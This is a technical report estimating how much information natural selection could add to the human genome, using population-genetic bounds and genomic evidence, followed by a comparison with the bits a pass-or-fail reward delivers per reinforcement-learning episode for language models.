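In 1995, Robert Worden proposed a limit on information expressed in bodies and behaviour, as opposed to DNA. He restates it in *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (2022), a postscript to the original paper. If half the members of a species have blue eyes and half have brown, and selection eventually leaves only blue, the species gains one bit. It also gains one bit if its spread of body weights narrows from 50 ± 10 kg to 50 ± 5 kg. Worden argued that if each pair has n offspring on average, the total cannot increase in the long run by more than about

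log₂(n/2) bits per generation

Four offspring allow one bit per generation, and sixteen allow three. All the traits of a species share this total, so each typically gains a small fraction of a bit.

The limit applies only to long-run averages. If moles lost their eyes because one gene switched off eye development, but the instructions for making an eye remained in their DNA, their descendants could regain complete eyes within a few generations.

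Worden's argument has also been used outside biology. According to *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)*, his paper is the source of the figure of three bits for 16 children in Yudkowsky's essay.

Worden concedes that his mathematics was not rigorous. Hledík (2024), in *Genetic information and biological optimization*, finds that the limit holds if genotype frequencies change without randomness and there is no recombination, the shuffling of parental genomes in sexual reproduction. The limit fails in a finite population because genetic drift, like selection, makes individuals more alike. A small population with two eye colours can become entirely blue-eyed by chance, and Worden's measure would count this as a gain of one bit even without any selection.

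The physicist David MacKay posed a more famous challenge in 1999. He modelled a population in which the fitter half of the offspring reproduces, and found a gain of about one bit per generation if mutation was the only source of variation. With recombination, the gain was on the order of √G bits per generation, where G is the size of the genome in bits, or around 10,000 bits per generation for a genome of 100 million bits. Worden replies that MacKay assumed additive fitness, meaning that each favourable letter contributes a fixed amount regardless of the others. Proteins do not fold that way, and a chain of chemical reactions stops if a single enzyme in it fails. This is a serious objection to the idea that selection could build a new protein or organ letter by letter at MacKay's rate. It has less force for the differences among living members of a species, and Nelson, who defends Haldane's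 stricter limit, considers it reasonable to treat their effects on fitness as largely independent.

### A bound that grows with population size

Hledík and colleagues proved a limit on D(X), the divergence between the population states that arise with selection and those that would arise under neutrality. The limit holds with or without recombination and does not require additive fitness. Because the information in an individual's genotype or traits cannot exceed D(X), the total that selection can build up at those levels is also limited.

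The proof starts with two successive generations. Let X be the state of the population now, meaning the frequency of every genotype in it, and let X′ be its state one generation later. The divergence of the pair from neutrality can be split in two ways:

D(X) + D(X′|X) = D(X′) + D(X|X′)

On the left is the divergence that already exists, plus what selection adds in moving from X to X′. On the right is the divergence of the new state, plus any remaining divergence in how the population got there. Rearranging gives the information gained in one generation:

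D(X′) − D(X) = D(X′|X) − D(X|X′) ≤ D(X′|X)

The inequality holds because a divergence is never negative.

The next step is to find out how large D(X′|X) can be. In the version of the model where selection acts on who becomes a parent, everything after that choice, including mutation and the shuffling of genomes, works the same way with or without selection. The offspring therefore cannot diverge from neutrality more than the parents do. If Y stands for the genotypes of the chosen parents, then

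D(X′|X) ≤ D(Y|X)

Now consider the choice of a single parent. Under neutrality, the chance of picking genotype g is simply its frequency x_g. With selection, the chance is x_g ŵ_g, where ŵ_g is the relative fitness of the genotype, or its expected number of offspring divided by the population average. The KL divergence between these two sets of chances is

C = Σ x_g ŵ_g log₂ ŵ_g

and this is what Hledík and colleagues call the cost of selection. It is zero if all genotypes are equally fit. If half the population carries genotypes with 20% more offspring than average and the other half carries genotypes with 20% fewer, it is 0.029 bits. If half the population cannot reproduce at all for genetic reasons, it is one bit (own arithmetic). Differences in family size that come from luck do not count.

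A population of N requires N parents in each generation if reproduction is asexual and 2N if every individual has two. Each parent is an independent draw, and the divergences of independent draws add up. Averaging over the states the population might be in gives the bound:

information gained per generation ≤ k × N × ⟨C⟩

Here ⟨C⟩ is the average cost, and k is 1 for asexual and 2 for sexual reproduction. Over many generations, the total gain is at most kN times the sum of the average costs.

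C is at most the logarithm of the highest relative fitness in the population. If a pair can raise at most n offspring and the population is stable, the fittest genotype has at most n/2 times the average number, so C is at most log₂(n/2), which is Worden's formula. If the average individual does 10% worse than the best one present, which is Haldane's figure, C is at most 0.15 bits (own arithmetic). Worden and Haldane were thus limiting roughly the right quantity, which the new bound multiplies by the number of parents.

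### Why weak selection is more efficient

The multiplication by population size is needed because selection has to be distinguished from drift, even though everyone in a population shares much the same genome. In one generation, selection of strength s shifts the frequency p of a variant by about sp(1 − p), while drift moves it randomly by about √(p(1 − p)/N), where N is the population size. Drift is smaller in a large population, so a shift of a given size is easier to distinguish from it. When the shift is small, its divergence from neutrality is Ns²p(1 − p)/(2 ln 2) bits, which is N times the cost C of selection on that variant (this report's own calculation, for asexual reproduction).

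Whether the population keeps this information depends on how the variant ends up. For a variant that starts as a single copy among N, Hledík and colleagues derive the information finally gained from its probability of fixation, f:

f log₂(Nf) + (1 − f) log₂[N(1 − f)/(N − 1)]

The table applies the formula to an asexual population of 100, in which a neutral variant has a 1% chance of fixation. These are our own calculations, which use standard approximations for the first three rows.

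| Advantage of the variant | Chance of fixation | Information gained (bits) | Total cost of selection (bits) | Bits gained per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 0.00007 | 0.0000007 | about 100 |
| 3% | 5.8% | 0.08 | 0.001 | about 80 |
| 10% | 18% | 0.5 | 0.011 | about 45 |
| Only carriers reproduce | 100% | 6.6 | 6.6 | 1 |

With the weakest selection, the population gains almost the 100 bits per unit of cost that the bound allows, but with the strongest selection it gains one bit per unit of cost.

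In the last row, all 100 parents in the first generation have to be the same individual. Without selection, the chance of this is (1/100)^100, so the population is briefly 664 bits away from what drift would have produced. But given enough time, an unselected population also has a one in 100 chance of ending up with the variant in every member, so the lasting difference is only 6.6 bits (own arithmetic). The other 658 bits reflected how quickly the variant spread, which leaves no trace in the genome. Hledík and colleagues describe this as selection mostly affecting a population's trajectory rather than its outcome.

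Kimura and Worden reached stricter limits because they treated the spread of a favourable variant as certain. This is effectively the case in the bottom row of the table, where the information gained equals the cost. The general bound is higher by a factor of kN, which is 100 for the population in the table and 20,000 for a sexual population of 10,000.

A high total also requires many variants. A variant with a 0.1% advantage contributes very little, so weak selection adds information quickly only if it acts on thousands or millions of sites at once. This is plausible for traits such as height, which depend on small effects scattered across the genome. It would not hold for a period when a few variants with large benefits dominated evolution.

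### The example of 600 million bits

Hledík and colleagues illustrate the bound with numbers close to those for humans: an effective population size of 10,000, two parents per individual, and a cost of 0.03 devoted to adding information. The bound is then

2 × 10,000 × 0.03 = 600 bits per generation

and in a million generations it would allow 600 million bits, a tenth of the maximum capacity of the human genome. They call the cost "meager". It is about that of the population in which half the members carry genotypes with 20% more offspring than average and half carry genotypes with 20% fewer. They also give a corresponding variance in relative fitness of 0.018, but their own formula for weak selection, C = V/(2 ln 2), gives a variance V of about 0.042 for this cost (own arithmetic). The discrepancy does not affect the 600 bits, which come directly from the cost.

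They write that "this is unlikely to have happened". Some of the selection was probably strong and therefore far less efficient. Selection may also have changed direction, undoing earlier adaptation. For example, a dry century might favour one set of variants and a wet century the opposite set. Both periods would involve the full number of deaths or failures to reproduce, but together they would leave little net change.

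The supply of mutations also limits how fast information accumulates, because selection cannot favour a letter that nobody carries. Hledík and colleagues also simulated populations that start without any adaptation and depend on continuing mutation. In these, the information built up over roughly 1/μ generations, where μ is the mutation rate per site. Yudkowsky's argument uses a rate of one mutation per 100 million letters per generation, which gives 100 million generations, a hundred times longer than the example lasts (own arithmetic). Selection can act sooner on variants already present in the population, but most letters of the genome do not vary much at any given time.

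The 600 bits are therefore an upper limit, and the actual amount is probably much lower. The limit is mainly useful for ruling out the claim that selection could not have added more than about one bit per generation.

### Adding information and maintaining it

Even perfectly efficient selection may add no information, because mutation constantly damages what is already there. Once a population is well adapted, harmful mutations arise about as fast as selection removes them. The amount of information then stays constant, even though individuals still differ in fitness and selection still requires some of them to die or fail to reproduce.

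The simulation of 1,000 weakly selected sites in a population of 40 shows how far the bound can exceed the gain. Once it reached a steady state, the population held 88 bits at a selection cost of 0.0012 bits per generation. With two parents per individual, the bound would still permit a gain of 0.096 bits per generation, or about 19,000 bits over the 200,000 further generations that Hledík and colleagues recorded, but the actual gain was zero (own arithmetic). An alternative bound, based on how fast a population moves towards higher fitness, avoids this problem because it falls to zero when adaptation stops. It is looser early on, when most of the selection cost goes into new adaptation.

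Maintenance, like accumulation, is cheapest when selection on each site is weak. If selection is strong, it removes every harmful mutation almost as soon as it appears. New mutations arise at a site Nμ times per generation across the population, and removing each costs about 1/(N ln 2) bits. One bit of information therefore costs μ/ln 2 per generation, which means that one unit of cost can maintain

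ln 2/μ ≈ 0.69/μ bits

If selection is weak and mutations are rare, the cost per site is about Nμs²/(2 ln 2), and each site holds about N²s²/(2 ln 2) bits. One unit of cost can then maintain about N/μ bits, more than N times as many as under strong selection. With a population of 10,000 and the same mutation rate as before, strong selection could maintain 69 million bits per unit of cost, and weak selection about a trillion (own arithmetic). A trillion bits is far more than the genome can hold, so genome length or some other constraint would set the limit first. Hledík and colleagues consider it an open problem how much information a real organism can maintain at a given cost.

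Sexual reproduction can greatly increase the amount of information that selection maintains in a genome. In *Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel*, Watkins (2008) imagines an imprisoned geneticist who can send messages only by selectively breeding fruit flies. She releases the last generation, and a colleague outside catches a single fly and reads its genome. The most information she can send this way equals the most that selection can maintain in a genome. For short genomes in which selection fixes every site, Watkins finds a limit of about 0.69/u bits, where u is the mutation rate per site. With sexual reproduction and very long genomes, in which selection only slightly biases each site, the limit grows as 1/u². At a mutation rate of one in 1,000, the maximum rises from about 700 bits to about 115,000 (own arithmetic). Without sex, the limit is only on the order of log(N)/u,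 where N is the population size, and matching the sexual figure would take an impossibly large population.

Very strong selection reduces these advantages, even with sex. In simulations of 10,000 sites, Hledík and colleagues found that sites began to interfere with one another once the cost of selection reached about 0.1 bits per generation. A favourable variant could disappear because its carriers had unfavourable variants elsewhere in the genome, and the population maintained less information than the same sites would have separately.

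In real populations, adding adaptive information and maintaining it both draw on the same limited surplus of offspring. The common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees already had a large stock of useful DNA, which mutation kept damaging in every later generation. A measurement of how much fitness varied among its descendants would include deaths that only preserved this DNA, so multiplying that measurement by population size and the number of generations would overstate how much information selection could have added.

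## What selection added on the human lineage

Hledík and colleagues' bound limits the information gained in one generation. Applying it to the whole human lineage requires estimates of the number of generations, the effective population size and the cost of selection. The number of generations is the best known. The population size changed a great deal, and the cost of selection is little more than a plausible guess. Human DNA offers a separate way to estimate the total, because it contains many of the changes that selection favoured.

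### Generations

The main case puts the split from chimpanzees at 5.5 to 6.3 million years ago, but fossils could support an earlier date. *Genomic Relationships and Speciation Times of Human, Chimpanzee, and Gorilla* describes a dispute over whether *Orrorin tugenensis* (6 million years old) and *Sahelanthropus tchadensis* (6 to 7 million) belong to the human line or to the earlier line that humans share with chimpanzees. If *Sahelanthropus* was already on the human line, the split probably happened more than 6.3 million years ago.

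Generation length, the average age of parents when their children are born, is about 25 years in wild chimpanzees and about 29 in human foraging societies, so it probably increased at some point on the human line. Dividing the shortest period by the longest generation gives 190,000 generations, and dividing the longest period by the shortest generation gives 252,000. The calculations below use 250,000, near the top of this range, because they estimate an upper limit. That number also corresponds to 6.5 million years at 26 years per generation (own arithmetic).

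### Population size

Geneticists infer the size of the ancestral population from the DNA of its living descendants. A stretch of human DNA and the matching stretch in a chimpanzee descend from a single copy, carried by an ancestor who lived before the two lineages split, often long before. According to *Strong Selective Sweeps on the X Chromosome in the Human-Chimpanzee Ancestor*, the time between that ancestor and the split averages 2Ne generations, where Ne is the effective size of the ancestral population. This time varies along the genome, so some stretches of human DNA are closer to a gorilla's than to a chimpanzee's.

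These mismatches are more common when the ancestral population was larger. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* used them to estimate an average Ne of 198,000 for the common ancestor of humans, chimpanzees and bonobos, compared with 132,000 for the older ancestor shared with gorillas. These figures may be too high, because the method also gives a high estimate for a population divided into groups that rarely interbred.

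The effective population later became much smaller. *Changing Population Size in McDonald–Kreitman Style Analyses* (Soni, Moutinho and Eyre-Walker, 2022) cites estimates that today's Ne is a tenth to a fifth of the ancestor's. If the ancestor's Ne was 198,000, today's would be about 20,000 to 40,000 (own arithmetic). But the ratio comes from older studies, which generally found a smaller ancestral population, and 10,000 remains the conventional figure for humans. Little is known about the population's size in between. It could have shrunk soon after the split and then partly recovered.

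Some geneticists infer from present-day genomes that human ancestors fell to about 1,300 breeding individuals roughly 900,000 years ago and stayed at that level for more than 100,000 years. Others argue that this crash is an artefact of the method. The dispute hardly affects the ceiling, because the crash would have lasted about 4,500 generations, less than 2% of the total (own arithmetic).

An early period of large population matters much more. Long-term estimates of Ne are usually harmonic means, which depend mostly on the smallest populations, but the bound sums population size over generations, so the largest populations contribute most. If Ne stayed at 198,000 for the first 50,000 generations and was 10,000 afterwards, the sum would be nearly five times what a constant 10,000 gives (own arithmetic).

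### Two ceilings

The classical rule of Kimura and Worden says that a population cannot gain more information than the cost of selection. At a cost of 0.03 bits per generation, it allows

250,000 × 0.03 = 7,500 bits

The bound of Hledík and colleagues also multiplies by the number of parents, which is two for each of 10,000 individuals:

250,000 × 2 × 10,000 × 0.03 = 150 million bits

Both calculations use the same history and the same cost of selection, so the 20,000-fold difference between their results comes entirely from the choice of theory. Uncertainty about dates matters far less. The larger figure is the safer upper bound, because the smaller one assumes that a favoured variant is certain to spread.

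The larger ceiling can also be written as a number of lives multiplied by the bits per life:

2.5 billion effective lives × 0.06 bits per life = 150 million bits

An effective life is one place in the idealised population for one generation. Each has two parents, and the choice of each parent contributes up to 0.03 bits. There were fewer effective lives than people and ancestors who ever lived. Expressing the ceiling as effective lives multiplied by bits per life makes it directly comparable with training episodes multiplied by bits per episode.

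The table shows how much the inputs could change the ceiling (own arithmetic). The low cost is a third of the middle one, a fraction chosen arbitrarily, and the high cost is the maximum allowed by Haldane's figure of 10%.

| Case | Effective lives | Bits per life | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low: 190,000 generations, Ne 10,000, cost 0.01 | 1.9 billion | 0.02 | 38 million bits |
| Middle: 250,000 generations, Ne 10,000, cost 0.03 | 2.5 billion | 0.06 | 150 million bits |
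| High: 250,000 generations, large early population, cost 0.15 | 11.9 billion | 0.30 | 3.6 billion bits |

The high case exceeds half the capacity of the genome, which suggests how loose the bound can be. Some of the selection also went into preserving what the ancestor already had, by acting against harmful mutations. Buffalo and Kern (2024) model this selection across the human genome in *A quantitative genetic model of background selection in humans*.

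### The differences between human and chimpanzee DNA

About 1.2% of the letters, or some 35 million, differ in the DNA that lines up between the two species. The inputs above give a similar figure. On average, matching stretches of DNA have been separate for about 240,000 generations since the split, plus another 300,000 to 400,000 before it. At one mutation per 100 million letters per generation on each line, 1.1 to 1.3% of the letters should differ (own arithmetic).

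If so, more than half of these differences began as variants in the ancestral population. Selection on the human line may still have determined which of them survived, but the mutations had already occurred.

Researchers find the changes on the human side by comparing humans and chimpanzees with a more distant relative. *Viruses are a dominant driver of protein adaptation in mammals* counts positions where chimpanzees and orangutans have the same letter and humans have a different one, excluding positions that still vary among living people. About half of the 35 million differences, or 17.5 million, should fall on the human side.

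Even if selection had fixed every one of those 17.5 million letters and each held the full two bits, they would store only 35 million bits, less than a quarter of the middle ceiling (own arithmetic). But most of them lie in DNA where selection has no detectable effect, and drift could have fixed many of the others.

### How the adaptive fraction is inferred

The McDonald–Kreitman test is the usual way to separate favoured changes from neutral ones. Some mutations in a gene change the protein it encodes (nonsynonymous mutations) and others do not (synonymous mutations). The test treats synonymous mutations as neutral and compares the numbers of the two kinds, first among the fixed differences between species and then among the variants still present within one species.

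If drift alone were at work, the ratio of nonsynonymous to synonymous changes should be the same in both comparisons. Strongly favoured mutations upset this balance. They spread so quickly that researchers seldom catch them as variants, but they accumulate as fixed differences, as *Adaptive Protein Evolution in Animals and the Effective Population Size Hypothesis* explains. The excess gives the adaptive fraction, α:

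α = 1 − (D_S × P_N)/(D_N × P_S)

D counts fixed differences, and P counts variants within the species. The subscripts N and S stand for nonsynonymous and synonymous. Suppose a set of genes has 100 nonsynonymous and 200 synonymous fixed differences, along with 40 nonsynonymous and 100 synonymous variants. From the 40 to 100 ratio among the variants, we would expect 80 nonsynonymous differences alongside the 200 synonymous ones. The test attributes the 20 extra nonsynonymous differences to selection, so α is 20/100, or 0.2 (own arithmetic).

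Murga-Moreno, Casillas and colleagues (2024), in *An efficient and robust ABC approach*, applied a refined version to human proteins, using genomes from 661 people of African descent. For proteins known to interact with viruses, they estimated α at about 0.25, with a range of 0.17 to 0.41. Viruses are a strong source of selection, but choosing these proteins does not seem to have raised the estimate, since overall α was no higher than in matched sets of other proteins. Only the part of α due to strong selection was higher.

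Soni and colleagues used a different measure for 16,344 genes, the number of adaptive protein changes divided by the number of protein changes that would have occurred if every mutation were neutral. Averaged over pairs of amino acids, this fraction was 0.049 for humans and chimpanzees, almost twice the 0.026 for fruit flies. Changing any of roughly 25 million letters in human genes would alter a protein. At the neutral rate, about 150,000 of them would have changed on the human side, so a fraction of 0.049 gives about 7,000 adaptive changes. Applying an α of 0.25 to the roughly 20,000 protein changes that did occur gives 5,000 (own arithmetic). The two estimates agree well, but they rely on the same basic test and share many of its weaknesses.

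### Why the estimates disagree

Slightly harmful variants make α too low because they can persist in a population for a while but rarely become fixed, which inflates the number of nonsynonymous variants. Weakly favoured variants have the same effect because they also persist for a while before they spread.

Changes in population size can bias the result in either direction. Selection is less effective in a small population, where more harmful variants drift to noticeable frequencies. The variants in living people reflect a fairly recent population, but the fixed differences accumulated over the whole period since the split and before it. If the earlier population was larger, the test expects too many harmful changes to have become fixed and leaves too few for adaptation to explain. In the model of Soni and colleagues, a test on a species with no adaptive evolution at all would report

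α = 1 − (N_d/N_p)^β

where N_d is the effective population size while the differences accumulated, N_p is the size reflected in present variants, and β describes how widely the effects of harmful mutations vary. Murga-Moreno and colleagues estimate β at about 0.2 in human proteins. If the earlier population was five times larger, α would be −0.38 when its true value was zero. A measured α of 0.25 would correspond to a true value of 0.46, or 0.53 if the earlier population was ten times larger (own arithmetic).

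Simulations confirm that the error can be large. Murga-Moreno and colleagues simulated a population that shrank from 1,000 to 50. The true adaptive fraction was 0.195, but a standard version of the test gave 0.077. When they added strong selection against harmful mutations in neighbouring DNA, the true fraction was 0.079, but the test gave −0.20. Their own method also performed poorly after severe population crashes.

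The human estimate may not be biased by this much, because the bias depends on the population sizes between the split and the present, which are unknown. If the population shrank early, most of the human-side changes that became fixed after the split did so in a small population, and the correction would be slight.

Biased gene conversion can also look like selection. When cells repair mismatched DNA during the formation of eggs and sperm, they tend to replace A or T with G or C, which helps some variants spread whether or not they are useful. Soni and colleagues repeated their analysis using only changes that this process does not affect, which meant discarding 80% of their data. Most of the patterns they had found in adaptive evolution remained, but the test did not show how much gene conversion inflates the overall rate.

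The choice of statistical method adds to the disagreement. *Genomic landscapes of natural selection in great apes* notes that methods for inferring the effects of mutations perform differently under different population histories, and that nobody knows which works best for great apes. An earlier analysis, *Assessing the Evolutionary Impact of Amino Acid Mutations in the Human Genome*, concluded that only 1% of the protein differences between humans and chimpanzees are slightly harmful and that the other 99% are neutral or favoured. Its estimate does not separate the neutral differences from the favoured ones.

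Even a mutation that selection favours may not add new information. A harmful mutation sometimes becomes fixed by chance, and selection later favours another that repairs the damage. *Estimating the proportion of beneficial mutations that are not adaptive in mammals* looks for such cases among mutations towards amino acids that are generally fitter across mammals. These mutations are beneficial, but they may only restore what an ancestor already had.

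### From adaptive changes to bits

Proteins account for a small part of the functional genome, and the adaptive fraction in the rest is much less certain. A favoured variant that spreads quickly carries neighbouring DNA with it, which reduces genetic diversity nearby. In *Pervasive Hitchhiking at Coding and Regulatory Sites in Humans*, Cai, Macpherson and colleagues (2009) compared human diversity with the local density of functional DNA and its divergence from chimpanzees, and found evidence of this effect around both genes and regulatory sequences. However, selection against harmful mutations also reduces nearby diversity, so the pattern is a poor basis for counting adaptive changes.

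The table therefore covers a wide range (own arithmetic). The low case counts only protein changes, uses the bottom of the range for α and allows one bit per change. The middle case includes all the constrained DNA that Rands and colleagues identified and assumes it changed at half the neutral rate. Its adaptive fraction of 10% is a guess, set below the figure for proteins because the exact sequence often matters less in regulatory DNA. The high case uses the broader estimate that 13% of the genome is constrained, assumes it changed at the full neutral rate, and uses an adaptive fraction close to the corrected values above.

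| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-side changes in functional DNA | 20,000 | 720,000 | 2.3 million |
| Adaptive fraction | 17% | 10% | 50% |
| Adaptive changes | 3,400 | 72,000 | 1.1 million |
| Bits stored per change | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Information stored | 3,400 bits | 140,000 bits | 2.3 million bits |

The middle figure is about 18 kilobytes. The low and high cases differ by a factor of nearly 700, mostly because they use different estimates of how many changes outside proteins were adaptive.

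These figures measure storage, whereas the ceilings limit how far selection can move a population from its neutral course. A fair comparison requires Kimura's measure, under which a variant that starts as a single copy in 10,000 people and becomes fixed counts as 14.3 bits. The middle case then comes to about a million bits, less than 1% of the 150-million-bit ceiling, and the high case to about 16 million (own arithmetic). Both are upper values, because many variants were already common when selection began to favour them, and selection rarely made fixation certain.

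By the same conversion, the classical rule's 7,500 bits would allow about 520 adaptive substitutions, and Haldane's rate of one every 300 generations would allow about 830. Even the low case has 3,400. Either the McDonald–Kreitman test overestimates the number of adaptive changes in proteins several times over, or the old limits are too strict. The second explanation is more likely, because the newer theory easily allows these counts. If each favoured variant raised reproduction by 1%, the middle case's 72,000 substitutions would require only about 0.004 bits per generation. The high case would require about 0.07, so its variants would need smaller advantages to fit within 0.03 (own arithmetic).

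By the earlier estimate, seven or eight million letters became constrained on the human line, with room for about 15 million bits. Most of those letters did not change. Selection only began to hold them in place, which made little difference in so short a time. Without selection, each letter had only about a 0.24% chance of changing since the split. Preventing those changes contributes at most 0.0035 bits per letter, or 26,000 bits in all (own arithmetic).

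By the same reasoning, the selection that preserved all 253 million constrained letters since the split represents up to 0.9 million bits. That is about as much as the middle case for adaptive change under Kimura's measure.

### Accelerated regions and structural changes

Some of the most striking changes are in human accelerated regions, short stretches of DNA that barely changed during most of vertebrate or mammalian evolution and then changed rapidly in humans. The best known, HAR1, is 118 letters long. Chimpanzees and chickens differ at only two of those letters, but humans have acquired 18 changes since splitting from chimpanzees.

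The low case leaves these regions out because most of them lie outside genes, while the middle case includes them among other constrained DNA. They would add little to either case, since the roughly 3,000 catalogued regions would store 60,000 bits at ten changes each (own arithmetic). Some of the acceleration may also not be adaptive. Every change in HAR1 replaced an A or T with a G or C, which is the pattern biased gene conversion would produce.

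Single-letter counts also leave out DNA that was duplicated, deleted or rearranged. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* reports that between 12.5% and 27.3% of an ape genome had no simple one-to-one match in another species, which is 5 to 15 times as much sequence as single-letter differences affected. Part of the mismatch arises because repetitive DNA is hard to align, and much of the rest is in repeats around the centres and ends of chromosomes, where the exact sequence may matter little.

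A few structural changes were probably important. The ape genomes confirmed human-specific genes that arose through duplication, including *SRGAP2C* and members of the *NOTCH2NL* family, which researchers associate with the evolution of the frontal cortex. A duplicated gene may contain tens of thousands of letters, but it adds little information at first because the sequence already existed. Specifying where to start copying, where to stop and where to put the copy takes about 95 bits, even if each position must be exact. Slightly more than 1,000 genes appear to have been gained, duplicated or lost between humans and each of the other apes. If all of these changes were adaptive and happened on the human side, they would total about 100,000 bits (own arithmetic). The true figure is presumably much smaller, though later changes within the new copies would add to it.

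A count of fixed changes also misses selection that preserves variety. The ape genomes show an example in the major histocompatibility complex, a group of genes that helps the immune system recognise infections. In some parts of the complex, versions found within a single species diverged as much as 14 million years ago. Selection has kept several of these versions in circulation, so the information is in the mix of versions rather than in any one DNA letter that everyone shares.

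### Weak selection on many variants

The McDonald–Kreitman test can miss selection so weak that favoured variants behave almost like neutral ones. About seven million neutral mutations would have arisen and become fixed on the human line since the split. Suppose selection made half of all new mutations 10% more likely to become fixed and the other half 10% less likely. In a population of 10,000, that takes an advantage or disadvantage of only about five parts in a million. The total departure from neutrality would be about 50,000 bits, or about 1.4 million if the chances shifted by 50% instead (own arithmetic). Nobody knows whether such weak selection was consistent enough to have this effect, but if it was, the information spread across these mutations could equal or exceed everything in the middle case.

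Ancient DNA provides direct evidence of many small changes because it lets researchers track a variant's frequency over thousands of years. The largest such study, *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, searched DNA from 15,836 people for variants whose frequencies rose or fell consistently over time. It found strong directional selection on many hundreds of variants during the past 10,000 years. Combinations of variants that predict traits today, such as body fat, also shifted by up to one standard deviation. However, the predictions come from industrialised societies, and according to the study, it is unclear how they relate to traits that were useful in the past.

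Other research suggests a more limited role for selection. *The contribution of gene flow, selection, and genetic drift* estimated how much each possible cause contributed to 5,000 years of genetic change in Europe. Migration and mixing between populations were the main causes, and selection-driven change was not common across the genome. Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson (2026), in *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA*, examined 7,244 people from five regions of the world and found only 31 statistically significant signals of selection.

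These findings conflict less than they appear to. Several hundred variants are a tiny fraction of the 9.7 million tested in the West Eurasian study, so they could all be under strong selection even if migration explained most of the change in the other variants. The European study makes the same point about earlier reports of selection. Weaker effects are also easier to detect in larger samples from one region than in smaller samples divided among five.

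It is harder to tell whether researchers have fully separated selection from migration, since the arrival of a new population can change thousands of variant frequencies at once. *Unveiling recent and ongoing adaptive selection in human populations* gives the example of the *FADS* genes, which help the body process fats. Ancient DNA showed that an apparent signal of strong selection on these genes in present-day Native American DNA was largely an artefact. Mixing between populations can also hide real selection. In *Leveraging ancient DNA to uncover signals of natural selection in Europe*, Pandey, Harris and colleagues (2024) scanned 708 samples spanning 7,000 years for signals that later mixing or drift had erased.

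Even on the most generous reading, the recent changes amount to few bits. If selection raises a variant from 50% to 60% of a population, reading that position in one person's genome gives 0.03 bits about the effect of selection. For 500 such variants, the total is 15 bits. The shift is more informative across the whole population, because drift would rarely move so many variants so far in the favoured direction. With an effective population size of 10,000 and about 380 generations, each shift provides about 1.5 bits, or 750 bits for all 500 (own arithmetic).

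That is about two bits per generation, well above the classical limit and far below the bound of 600. At that rate, 250,000 generations would add half a million bits, but there is little reason to think the rate was sustained for that long. Farming and dense settlement changed living conditions within a few thousand years, and variants that selection favours can still be lost if they have not become fixed. The West Eurasian study contrasts its results with earlier evidence that strongly favoured mutations rarely swept to fixation over the longer course of human evolution. If that is right, most of the adaptive substitutions in the middle case must have spread slowly, or from variants that were already common.

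## How many bits an episode delivers and how many the weights keep

In the middle case for the human lineage, selection could deliver at most 0.06 bits per effective life. The corresponding limit for a training episode with a pass-or-fail reward is one bit, and it is much lower when the model nearly always or almost never passes the task.

### The entropy of a pass-or-fail reward

If p is the model's pass rate on a task, the reward for one attempt has an entropy of

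H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

At a pass rate of p, a pass provides log₂(1/p) bits and a fail provides log₂(1/(1 − p)) bits. H(p) is the average of the two, weighted by how often each occurs. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) shows that the slope of H(p) is log₂((1 − p)/p), which is zero only at p = 0.5, so a 50% pass rate gives the most information. The table's last column gives the share of 16-attempt groups in which every attempt has the same result (own arithmetic).

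| Pass rate | Bits from a pass | Bits from a fail | Average bits per attempt | Groups of 16 with identical results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.003% |
| 10% | 3.3 | 0.15 | 0.47 | 19% |
| 1% | 6.6 | 0.014 | 0.08 | 85% |
| 0.1% | 10.0 | 0.0014 | 0.011 | 98% |

At a 1% pass rate, 100 attempts provide about eight bits, most of them from the single pass. Very easy tasks are just as uninformative, since a 99% pass rate also gives 0.08 bits per attempt. Pass rates nearer 50% lose little of the one-bit maximum, and two passes in eight attempts still give 0.81 bits per attempt.

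*Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, a personal blog post, describes 60 small training runs to learn a random number between 1 and N. A learner that sees the number needs one episode, while one told only whether its guess was right should, in theory, need a number of episodes proportional to N. The post reports that the runs matched the theory. With N = 1,024, the number contains ten bits, but finding it takes about 512 guesses on average, so each guess provides about 0.02 bits (own arithmetic).

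Even a full bit is very little when spread over the text of an attempt. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* says that the first version of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, used about 12,000 tokens per problem on a mathematics competition, and a later version about 23,000. One bit per 12,000 tokens is about 0.00008 bits per token (own arithmetic). By contrast, Thinking Machines Lab estimates that a model training on existing text needs around one bit of information per token to memorise it.

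### Groups that produce no update

The common training method in these experiments is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. It uses the group averages described earlier, and also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A group produces no update if its attempts all pass or all fail. For a group of G attempts, the chance of this is

p^G + (1 − p)^G

At a 1% pass rate, all 16 attempts fail 85% of the time. The model uses full compute to generate those attempts, but they contribute nothing to training.

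Developers often remove such tasks in advance. *TUDUM* (2026) describes training a 27-billion-weight Qwen model to reason in Turkish. Before training, a filter removed 1,652 mathematics questions that the model always failed and 531 that it always solved, leaving 2,339. Nearly half the original set would have been useless at the start of training (own arithmetic).

The entropy figures already account for these wasted groups. At a 1% pass rate, the 16 rewards in a group have a combined entropy of 1.3 bits. About 0.6 bits of this is uncertainty over whether the group will contain both results. The rest comes from the 15% of groups that do, where identifying which attempt succeeded provides about 4.6 bits per group. Reducing the 0.08 bits per attempt by 85% would therefore count the same loss twice (own arithmetic).

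### The one-bit argument

The claim that an episode delivers about one bit comes from John Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab. They treat the reward function, the rule that decides which answers score, as an unknown R, and ask how much a single update G = S × Adv can reveal about it. The argument has three premises:

1. The direction S depends only on the model and the attempt, so it reveals nothing about R that the training history did not already reveal.
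2. R affects the update only through the advantage, Adv, which is one number for the whole attempt.
3. Adv has only a few possible values.

The conclusion then follows from the data processing inequality, a theorem that no calculation on data can add information about where the data came from. G is calculated from S and Adv, so it cannot reveal more about R than the two reveal together. By the first premise S reveals nothing, which leaves only what Adv adds once S is known. A number cannot reveal more than its own entropy, so for any given training history

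I(G; R) ≤ H(Adv)

If the advantage has B possible values, its entropy is at most log₂ B bits, regardless of the model's size. If the base model never passes, the advantage has zero entropy and the model learns nothing.

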